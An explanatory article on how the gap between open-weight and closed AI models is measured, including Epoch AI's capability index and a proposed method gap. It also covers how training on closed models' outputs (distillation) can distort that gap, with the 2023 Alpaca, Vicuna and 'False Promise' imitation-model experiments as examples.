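# Distillation from closed models and the measured gap between open and closed AI

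## How the open-closed gap is measured and how closed models' outputs reach open ones

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Well-known examples include DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi series and Z.ai's GLM series, all from Chinese companies. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's servers. Customers can only send it text and get text back, through a product or a programming interface (API).

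Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its data recipe. In a September 2026 report, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Testing such a model doesn't necessarily tell outsiders what its developer trained it on.

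Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. People use that figure to judge both how soon a new capability will be free to download and how far the developers of open models trail in know-how. Benchmarks are direct evidence only of how soon a capability will be available. Know-how is harder to judge because some developers train their models partly on text generated by closed models, a practice now generally called distillation. The model that generates the text is called the teacher, and the model trained on it is called the student.

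### Where a teacher's text enters training

Developers usually train a language model in four stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Some closed-model text enters this data by accident, since people post chatbot answers online and web crawlers collect them. Developers also use existing models to clean up and rewrite documents. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that most distillation is of this fairly harmless kind.

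Midtraining continues the same training on a smaller, more selective body of text, with more mathematics, code and worked problems. Developers who want many worked problems can use a stronger model to write them.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict example responses to prompts. Developers use a teacher's outputs most often at this stage. They collect prompts, send them to the teacher, discard the bad answers and train the student on the rest. The data set is small compared with a pretraining corpus. For Olmo 3, an openly documented American model, it was 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects.

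In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can check the answer, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A teacher's text cannot replace the student's own attempts. Interconnects describes this as the main limit on distillation, because generating attempts takes up most of the computation in reinforcement learning and the student has to generate them itself. The developer still has to build and pay for the reinforcement learning, but a teacher can help in limited ways. It can grade answers that no program can check, which Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of having Claude do. SFT on a teacher's solutions beforehand can also make enough of the student's attempts succeed for it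 to learn from them.

### What an API lets through

"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced it in 2015 for training a student to match the teacher's output probabilities. At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which may hold a hundred thousand entries or more. Write p(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to token v, and q(v) for the student's. Distillation in the original sense adjusts the student to make this sum small:

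−Σ p(v) log q(v), taken over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the teacher assigns a 90% probability to "Canberra" and 6% to "Sydney" after the words "The capital of Australia is", with the rest spread thinly over other words. From this one position, the student learns that Canberra is right, that Sydney is the most likely mistake, and roughly how likely that mistake is.

Training on sampled text gives the student much less information per position. The student gets only the one token y that the teacher produced, and training lowers −log q(y). If the teacher's text is an unfiltered random sample from its probabilities, −log q(y) averaged over many samples equals the sum above, so both methods train the student toward the same probabilities. Sampling adds noise, so the student needs more text to learn the same thing.

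An ordinary API normally allows only the sampled version of distillation, because it returns text without the probabilities. Some APIs have offered probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which is far short of the full distribution. Even the full distribution would be hard to use, since two developers' models often split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up. With an open-weight teacher, access to the probabilities is not a problem, because anyone who runs the model can read all of them. Because APIs normally don't provide that access, Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), calls the present use of "distillation" an abuse of terminology. That use has stuck, so below the word means training one model on text generated by another, unless the original sense is named.

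Closed developers usually also withhold the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, or give customers only a summary of it. Open-weight reasoning models show it in full. Google at first let users see the traces of its Gemini models but quickly hid them, and Interconnects suggests it probably did so for fear of distillation. A developer who queries a closed model today can therefore expect final answers, code, records of the model's actions and perhaps a summary of its reasoning.

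### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published its most recent general estimate of the gap on 29 May 2026. In it, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that since January, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes later gap estimates, but these cover single fields such as cybersecurity.

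The ECI condenses a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Such a scale is useful because developers and testers run different models on different benchmarks, and because old benchmarks stop telling models apart once every new one scores near 100%. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), on which the index rests, resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

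expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all the Cs, Ds and αs together to match the known results as closely as possible. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

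How much an 8-point difference changes a model's score on a given test depends on the test's slope. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. By the formula, a model that moves from 142 to 150 should go from 33% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 43% to 59% on WeirdML. When Epoch AI launched the index, it also observed that a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete half the time. At that rate, an 8-point increase would correspond to tasks about three times as long.

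Edwards and Emberson measured the gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the open-weight model with the highest ECI up to that day and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than it. The lag is the number of days from that date to the day being measured, and the headline figure is the average lag over the period.

ECI scores carry error because they rest on a limited set of results. Epoch therefore resampled those results many times, with replacement, and refitted the index to each sample (a bootstrap). If the open-weight model scored higher than an earlier frontier model in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch considered the frontier model "not significantly better" and counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up.

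This rule is generous to open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. But Kimi K2.6's uncertainty interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and overlaps most of Gemini's, so under the 5% rule it could well count as level. The less certain an open model's score is, the stronger the closed models it can count as matching, and the shorter the measured lag. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

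The gap in points needs no such rule. It is the difference between the two best scores on each day, averaged over the window, and Epoch gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 around the figure of 8. The scores published with the estimate show how much it moved each time a new model took the lead on either side:

| From (2026) | Best open-weight model | ECI | Best closed model | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
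| 1 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 7.7 |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 6.0 |
| 5 February | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 7.7 |
| 19 February | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 March | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 9.5 |
| 7 April | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 7.8 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 6.1 |
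| 23 April | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 7.8 |

Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves. A smaller uncertainty is that Epoch's data list DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released on 24 April, without an ECI. If V4-Pro was better than Kimi K2.6, the gap in the last weeks of the window was narrower than the table shows.

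Epoch AI's earlier edition, from October 2025, gave a headline lag of three months, based on fuller estimates of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points (0 to 14). It covered January 2023 to October 2025, and the gap closed completely at times during that period. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, for example, rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The October edition averaged the lag across ECI levels, while the May edition averaged it across days. A daily average gives more weight to long waits between open releases, because the lag grows with each day of waiting. Epoch describes the May gap as slightly larger, but the change of method and the wide interval around the October estimate make this weak evidence that open models fell further behind.

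### Points and months

The four-month and 8-point gaps describe the same models over the same five months, but they do not match at the frontier's usual pace. Scores rose about 16 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130, June 2024) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4, April 2026). At a round 15 points a year, 8 points would take about 6.4 months (8 ÷ 15 × 12). Epoch likens the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests an even longer gap, since OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart.

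Most of the mismatch probably comes from the 5% rule, which shortens the lag in months but doesn't change the gap in points. The stricter rule gives six months, which is close to 6.4. So "four months" is best read as the age of the newest frontier model whose score is not clearly higher than the best open model's, and "six months" as the lag in the estimated scores.

A gap in months also depends on how fast the frontier moves. If closed models gained 30 points a year, the same 8 points would equal 3.2 months, and open developers would appear to have halved their lag without coming any closer in score.

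Other measurements give a similar range, with differences that come partly from the method. The newest, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, uses a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. When the model's weights came out on 4 November, the figure was 64 days. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so estimates taken on release days look shorter than averages over time. Mozilla's September report put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware.

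The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a cybersecurity version of the ECI to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and found a lag of six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the lag varied with task length, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The open-weight GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on a set of 70 separate tasks and about seven months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks, though the institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios.

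All of these calculations use test results and release dates. Epoch AI calculates the ECI from benchmark performance alone, with no assumptions about a model's developer or the computing power behind it. The formula also doesn't include training data. Two open models with the same scores on the same benchmarks therefore receive the same ECI and count as equally far behind, even if one developer wrote all its own SFT examples and the other collected them from a closed model's API.

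## When distillation makes the gap misleading

Treating open-weight models with equal scores as equally far behind is right if the question is what people can download and run. It can mislead if the question is what their developers could build without closed models' text. Three scores on a common scale such as the ECI keep these questions apart:

- C is the score of the best closed model.
- O(1) is the score of the best open-weight model as things are, with open developers able to collect closed models' outputs.
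- O(0) is the score the best open-weight model would have had on the same date if open developers had never had that access.

The gaps follow by subtraction:

measured gap = C − O(1)

method gap = C − O(0)

distillation contribution = O(1) − O(0)

The method gap therefore equals the measured gap plus the distillation contribution. Benchmarks measure C and O(1), but nobody can observe O(0), which is how open models would have performed without distillation.

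In that world, open developers have the same staff, chips, money and time, and they can replace the missing text. They might pay experts to write examples, generate examples with their own models or run more reinforcement learning. Deleting the teacher's text from a real training recipe without replacing it would usually give a score below O(0), and so overstate distillation's contribution.

Open developers in that world also keep everything they have learned from rivals in other ways. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with little computing power to get more out of it: invent better methods, rebuild methods that richer developers found first, or train on the outputs of those developers' models. The method gap excludes only the third. A developer who reads the closed developers' papers and hires their former researchers still counts as working without closed models' text, even though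 many of the ideas came from other developers.

In an example with invented numbers, the best closed model scores 160. Developer A's open-weight model, trained partly on text from closed models, scores 150, but would have scored 144 without that text. Developer B's open-weight model scores 146 and was trained without such text, directly or indirectly. The measured gap is 160 − 150 = 10 points. Without access to closed outputs, B would have had the best open model, so O(0) is 146, the method gap is 14 points and the distillation contribution is 4 points. If the frontier rises 15 points a year, the measured gap equals 8 months and the method gap about 11.

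Distillation gave A's model 6 points but raised the best open score by only 4, because B's model was 4 points behind and would otherwise have led. An accurate estimate of how much distillation from closed models improved the leading open model is therefore an upper limit on how much it raised the best open score.

The trend in the measured gap can mislead as well as its level. Suppose that a year later (these numbers are invented too) C is 175, O(1) is 167 and O(0) is 161. The method gap is still 14 points, but the measured gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8 because distillation's contribution grew from 4 points to 6. This makes open developers look as if they are catching up. Conversely, if closed developers found a way to block distillation, the measured gap would widen without open developers having lost any skill.

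Distillation's contribution can also be negative. Suppose an open model already solves hard math problems by working through them at length, and its developer fine-tunes it on a closed model's short final answers. The student may learn to skip the working and get more problems wrong. If that lowered the best open score from 150 to 148, with C at 160, the contribution would be −2. The measured gap would be 12 points and the method gap 10, so correcting for distillation would narrow the gap instead of widening it as usual.

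Deliberate distillation probably seldom lowers a model's score, because a developer who tests the model with and without the teacher's text will drop a harmful teacher. Harm is more likely when the text gets into the training data by accident or when the developer can't afford to train both versions. A developer might also knowingly accept a slightly lower score because a teacher costs less than human experts.

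### Why "confound" is the wrong word

Distillation resembles a confounder in comparisons between open and closed models. In statistics, a confounder is an outside factor that influences two things and so creates a misleading relation between them. For example, hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and drownings, so the two rise together even though neither causes the other. A statistician can remove this misleading relation by comparing days with the same temperature.

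In distillation, the closed model itself changes the open model's score, because its outputs become the open model's training data. Statisticians call it interference when what happens to one member of a comparison affects the result for another. Vaccine trials can have the same problem. If vaccinated people stop passing on a disease, their unvaccinated neighbors also get sick less often, so the difference between the two groups understates the vaccine's effect.

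When open developers distill from closed models, growth in the measured gap can understate a closed developer's progress. Suppose a closed developer improves its model by 10 points, and open developers, by training on the new model's outputs, gain 4 points that they would not otherwise have gained. The measured gap grows by 6 points, although the closed developer's own work added 10. Collecting more benchmark results would measure the 6-point increase more precisely but would not correct the understatement.

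Open developers also influence closed ones. Epoch AI points out that rich developers can copy poor ones, especially when the poor ones publish their models, and that researchers move in both directions. C might therefore be lower in a world without open models. The method gap holds C at its actual value because it concerns only what open developers gain from closed outputs, so it does not describe how the two groups would compare if they had never been in contact.

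### What a steady lag can show

Epoch AI describes open models as trailing the frontier by a roughly constant lag, which can look like a sign of copying. A developer can't collect a teacher's outputs until it has access to the teacher, and then it needs time to collect them, train the student and test it. If that work takes about the same time for each model, open models will trail by about that long.

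But independent work can produce the same pattern. If two groups improve at the same rate and one starts with less computing power, the gap between them stays the same. Epoch AI tentatively gives a similar explanation for Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models. It guesses that their shortfall in capability hasn't changed much because their overall shortfall in computing power hasn't either.

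Developers can also rediscover a breakthrough after a fairly regular delay, because knowing that something works helps them decide where to put their effort. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. It cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which several developers followed with their own within months, and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, using limited public information. So a lag of several months can arise when people rebuild a method from hints, without a large supply of the original system's outputs.

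The lag isn't steady on every measure. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras. Using benchmarks they chose for each era, they timed how long open models took to match its first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has roughly halved with each era, but this rests on three eras and on their choice of models and benchmarks. Even if the trend is real, it is as ambiguous as a steady lag, because either better distillation or better engineering could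 cause it. Cloutier and colleagues credit a mixture of reverse engineering, replication and distillation.

Other observations would separate copying from rediscovery better than the length of the lag does. The most direct would be an open model reaching a capability before any closed model that its developer could query. No teacher could have demonstrated that capability, so the developer must have added something of its own. Beating one closed model would not be enough, since another might already have had the capability. Being first would also not prove that distillation contributed nothing, because a developer could start from a teacher's examples and then surpass the teacher with reinforcement learning.

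New methods are also good evidence of know-how, because users of an API can't see how the developer trained the model. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with two notable methods: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning procedure that needs less computing power. According to the same essay, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They would have less reason to do that if they could simply copy finished models. But distillation also requires experiments, so this shows only that copying hasn't replaced research.

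Timing offers another test. Developers can start copying a closed model's outputs only when they get access to it, but they can start trying to rediscover its capabilities as soon as they learn what it can do. These dates are sometimes far apart. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. If a closed developer announced a capability and then withheld the model for six months, open models that depended on its outputs would make little progress on that capability during the wait, while open models from developers who were working it out for themselves might arrive before the closed model was released.

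A sudden loss of access would be informative for the same reason. If closed developers cut off the accounts that an open developer was using, and its next models then improved more slowly than those of developers who had never relied on closed outputs, that would suggest distillation had contributed a lot. If its rate of improvement did not change, distillation had probably contributed little, or the developer had found another way to get closed outputs.

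### Web text, mini models and the skill of distilling

The definitions depend on what counts as access to closed models' outputs, which is hard to settle because web crawlers pick up some of those outputs by accident. Thinking Machines, an American company, released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. Its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a disclosure in the European Union's format, lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with crawls from 2025 and 2026, which probably contain some chatbot answers. The format has providers report AI-generated data that they created or had others create for them, so a chatbot's answer on a stranger's blog, for example, would not normally appear there.

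O(0) should leave accidental web text in place and remove only text that somebody collected from a closed model in order to train another model. That includes text a data vendor collected for the developer and published collections of chatbot conversations that the developer downloads for SFT. If O(0) also required a web without the accidental text, nobody could estimate it, and it would describe a world in which closed developers, who crawl the same web, also had different training data.

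Closed developers also distill their own models. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's "mini" models, smaller and cheaper versions of its main ones. In head-to-head comparisons, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Although the technique can be the same one that an open developer uses on a closed model's outputs, OpenAI built both the teacher and the student, so the student's score reflects OpenAI's own know-how and C needs no adjustment. The same holds when an open developer distills its own larger model, provided that the larger model did not learn from closed models' outputs.

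Distilling well also takes skill. A developer has to choose prompts that elicit what the student lacks and decide how much of the teacher's text to mix with other data. Suppose two open developers would both score 144 without a teacher (the numbers are again invented), but with the same closed outputs, one reaches 150 and the other 146. The contributions are 6 points and 2, and because the teacher was the same, the difference comes from the developers' skill. Yet if the best closed model scores 160, both developers are 16 points behind by the method gap. The contribution depends on both the teacher and the developer, but the method gap excludes all of it, including the part due to the developer's skill.

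Leaving that skill out is reasonable if the aim is to judge what open developers could do without closed teachers. They could still apply some of it to their own larger models, and O(0) should include that, but it can't replace a stronger teacher. Epoch AI argues that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps a developer catch up, and that only better methods and data of its own give it a chance to overtake them.

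### Inkling and chains of teachers

Inkling is a harder case because its known teachers were open models. Thinking Machines pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The fine-tuning took a small fraction of the computing power, and most went to reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

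Inkling has no known contribution from distillation if we count only direct use of closed models. But Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 (Kimi Team, 2026), so anyone can use that model as a teacher. The accusation alone doesn't establish that Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's outputs, but if Moonshot did, those outputs may have influenced Inkling indirectly through Kimi.

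The definition of O(0) can account for this if it applies to all open developers at once. Moonshot would then have had no closed outputs either. Kimi K2.5 would probably still exist, perhaps as a weaker model, and Thinking Machines could still have learned from it. Inkling's indirect gain from closed models is therefore the difference between learning from the actual Kimi K2.5 and learning from the version built without them. That is less than Inkling's total gain from Kimi if Moonshot could have built a useful teacher without closed outputs.

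Inkling's published scores show that it did not simply inherit Kimi's abilities. The table also includes Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra for comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 87.2% | 87.9% | 86.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | Specialist knowledge | 29.7% | 29.4% | 26.6% |
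| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | The same, with tools allowed | 46.0% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 77.6% | 76.8% | 70.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at a computer's command line | 63.8% | 51.3% | 56.4% |
| MCP Atlas | Using software tools | 74.1% | 64.0% | 44.7% |

Inkling, Kimi K2.5 and Nemotron score almost the same on GPQA Diamond, so the match between Inkling and Kimi is weak evidence of copying. On Terminal-Bench and MCP Atlas, Inkling is at least 10 points ahead of Kimi, its teacher. Imitation is unlikely to account for that lead. Reinforcement learning is the most likely source, although Thinking Machines ran Terminal-Bench with its own testing setup, which may have raised Inkling's score. These results don't show how much Kimi contributed. Nor does the small share of computing power used for the first round of SFT, since the reinforcement learning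 may have depended on that round.

Outsiders know about Kimi's role because Thinking Machines chose to mention it in its announcement. In its training-content summary, the company disclosed only that internal and third-party models helped produce synthetic data, although it was asked on the form to identify them. If another developer filled in the form the same way and published no such announcement, outsiders would have no way to trace the models behind its synthetic data.

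The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* reported that the company planned to use fully self-contained post-training data for its next model. If Inkling wrote the new examples, though, they could still pass on some of what it had learned from Kimi. Thinking Machines released the successor on 5 November. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports scores well above the first generation's, which the company attributes to improvements at every step of training, including more efficient pretraining and a large reinforcement-learning run. Because so much changed at once, comparing the two generations' scores can't isolate the effect of changing the teacher.

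Chains like this may be common. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a flow from American closed models to Chinese open-weight models, through alleged unauthorized extraction, and then to Western developers, who may lawfully train on the Chinese models. The venture capital firm also cites a count in which Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. A developer who adapts Qwen starts from its weights and so inherits whatever it learned from any teacher model, without having to collect that teacher's text.

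### Whether the gap needs correcting at all

There is a good case for not adjusting the measured gap for distillation when the question is what models can do. A company choosing a model wants to know how well it will do the work, and a government worried about freely downloadable hacking tools wants to know what those tools can do. A model that learned to find software flaws from Claude is as useful to an attacker as one that learned the same skill without distillation. Adding distillation's contribution to the gap would make open models look weaker than they are.

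Some decisions depend on what would happen if access changed. Suppose a government is considering whether to help closed developers keep foreign companies from collecting their models' outputs. The measured gap describes open models whose developers can collect those outputs. If the policy worked completely, the gap would widen over time towards the method gap, and the difference between the two is the most it could achieve. The policy would affect only later open models, since people have already downloaded the existing ones.

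Sequoia Capital makes a similar point about Western companies that rely on Chinese open models. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, products built on the existing ones would keep working but fall behind. Sequoia argues that a stronger teacher lets a developer learn some of what it would otherwise have to discover at greater expense, and that the problem returns with each new generation. Sequoia doesn't measure how much a teacher saves, and it is arguing for American companies to get a legal right to train on American closed models. Still, its argument shows why users who care only about capability may have reason to ask where that capability came from. The measured gap is enough for choosing a model today, but anyone planning around the next three generations also needs some idea of what their developers can do without a teacher.

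The case for leaving the gap alone also depends on scores reflecting what a model can do. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but that SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the products Anthropic has built around Fable and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect stand-in for real work. If training on a teacher's outputs raises benchmark scores more than it raises usefulness, the measured gap is too small even for someone who only wants to choose a model. Adding the distillation contribution to the gap would overcorrect, because that contribution includes real ability as well as inflated scores. Someone choosing a model instead needs tests that more closely resemble the work they will use it for.

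## Style without capability in the imitation models of 2023

In 2023, several academic groups trained small open models on text from ChatGPT and related models, for a few hundred dollars each. Whether this distillation seemed to work depended on the test. The imitation models looked nearly as good as ChatGPT when people or other AI models compared answers side by side, but they did far worse on exams, math problems and programming tests.

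### Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala

All three groups started from LLaMA, a family of language models Meta had just released to researchers. Meta had only pretrained these models, so they could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on a closed model's answers was a cheap way to turn them into chatbots.

Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) came first, in March. The researchers took 175 human-written instructions with answers and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT, generate 52,000 more. Generating the text cost under $500, and fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on it cost under $100. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. But Alpaca got basic facts wrong, such as the capital of Tanzania, and seemed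 to hallucinate more often than text-davinci-003.

Vicuna followed at the end of the month. A team from several universities fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people post their exchanges with ChatGPT. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The announcement's title rounded this to "90%", with an asterisked note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The team also warned that Vicuna was poor at math and reasoning, and that GPT-4 was not very good at judging math and coding answers.

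Koala, from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, was another fine-tuned LLaMA-13B. The lab trained it on conversations from the web, focusing on those with strong closed models such as ChatGPT, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Koala* entry.

### The False Promise experiments

In May, Koala's seven makers and one colleague published a much less hopeful assessment of this approach, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers, varying the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

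The main data set in "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" was ShareGPT-Mix, which combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. Collecting it didn't require OpenAI's API, because users had already posted the text online.

About 70 crowd workers then compared ChatGPT's answers with the imitation models' answers on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more often.

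Gudibande and colleagues also ran three automatic benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions), and HumanEval (tests of whether the programs a model writes work). The models fine-tuned on ShareGPT-Mix did not improve on their base models on any of the three, and in some cases their scores fell as the amount of imitation text grew. But both the benchmark scores and the ratings rose steadily with the size of the base model.

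The results on Natural Questions show the failure of broad imitation, along with an exception:

| Model | No imitation | ShareGPT-Mix | Synthetic quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA-13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 31% | – | – |

For the last column, Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-and-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set, which is meant for development, and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar pairs. Fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on the generated pairs narrowed its gap with ChatGPT from 11 points to 4. Fine-tuning it on general conversations instead widened the gap to 16 points.

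Part of this contrast may come from answer format. The benchmark accepts an answer only if it exactly matches a reference answer, which is usually a few words long. ShareGPT-Mix trains a model to write paragraphs, while the synthetic questions train it to reply in a few words. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the declines came from a mismatch between conversational training text and the benchmarks. So both the fall from 20% to 15% and the rise to 27% may overstate how much the model's knowledge changed.

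### Why the ratings rose

The imitation models had learned to write like ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues measured this by comparing each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. To get a rough ceiling, they also compared two ChatGPT answers to each prompt.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
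| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

On most of these measures, most of the improvement came from the first 20 million tokens of training text. After that the models had little style left to learn, which helps explain why the crowd workers' ratings soon stopped rising as more text was added.

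One prompt was a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can't easily see that. Gudibande and colleagues also removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the ratings left out one of the models' weak points.

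Some of the improvement was real. The base models often strayed from the task, whereas the imitation models did what the prompt asked, which makes a chatbot much more useful. Imitating ChatGPT also taught them to decline to write toxic text. But it was a mistake to take these improvements as evidence that the models knew as much as ChatGPT or could solve the same problems.

### Format from fine-tuning, knowledge from pretraining

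Gudibande and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a model most of its capabilities, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on knowledge acquired in pretraining. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B were each pretrained on a trillion tokens. The largest imitation data set had 150 million tokens, or 0.015% as many.

Even a small imitation dataset can convey style strongly, because lists and a confident tone recur in thousands of answers, while a particular fact may appear once or not at all. Adding more conversations of the same kind therefore repeats the style but supplies few of the facts that a test covers. Task-specific imitation does better because all of its examples concern the kind of question on the test. A larger base model helps on a wider range of questions, since it has usually learned more in pretraining.

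Imitation may even lead a model to make up facts. If the teacher's answer contains a fact that the student hasn't learned, fine-tuning trains the student to state it anyway. Gudibande and colleagues warn that after many such examples, the student may learn to guess confidently.

These experiments used model size as a proxy for the quality of the base model. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning four models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of human-written and GPT-written examples. MMLU scores rose with the amount of pretraining data, from 32.6% for OPT (180 billion tokens) to 34.8% for Pythia (300 billion), 44.8% for LLaMA (1 trillion) and 49.2% for LLaMA-2 (2 trillion). The models also differed in other ways, such as the quality of their pretraining text.

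Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a stronger claim in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples, totalling about 750,000 tokens. The examples came from sources such as question-and-answer websites and the researchers' own writing, with none from a chatbot.

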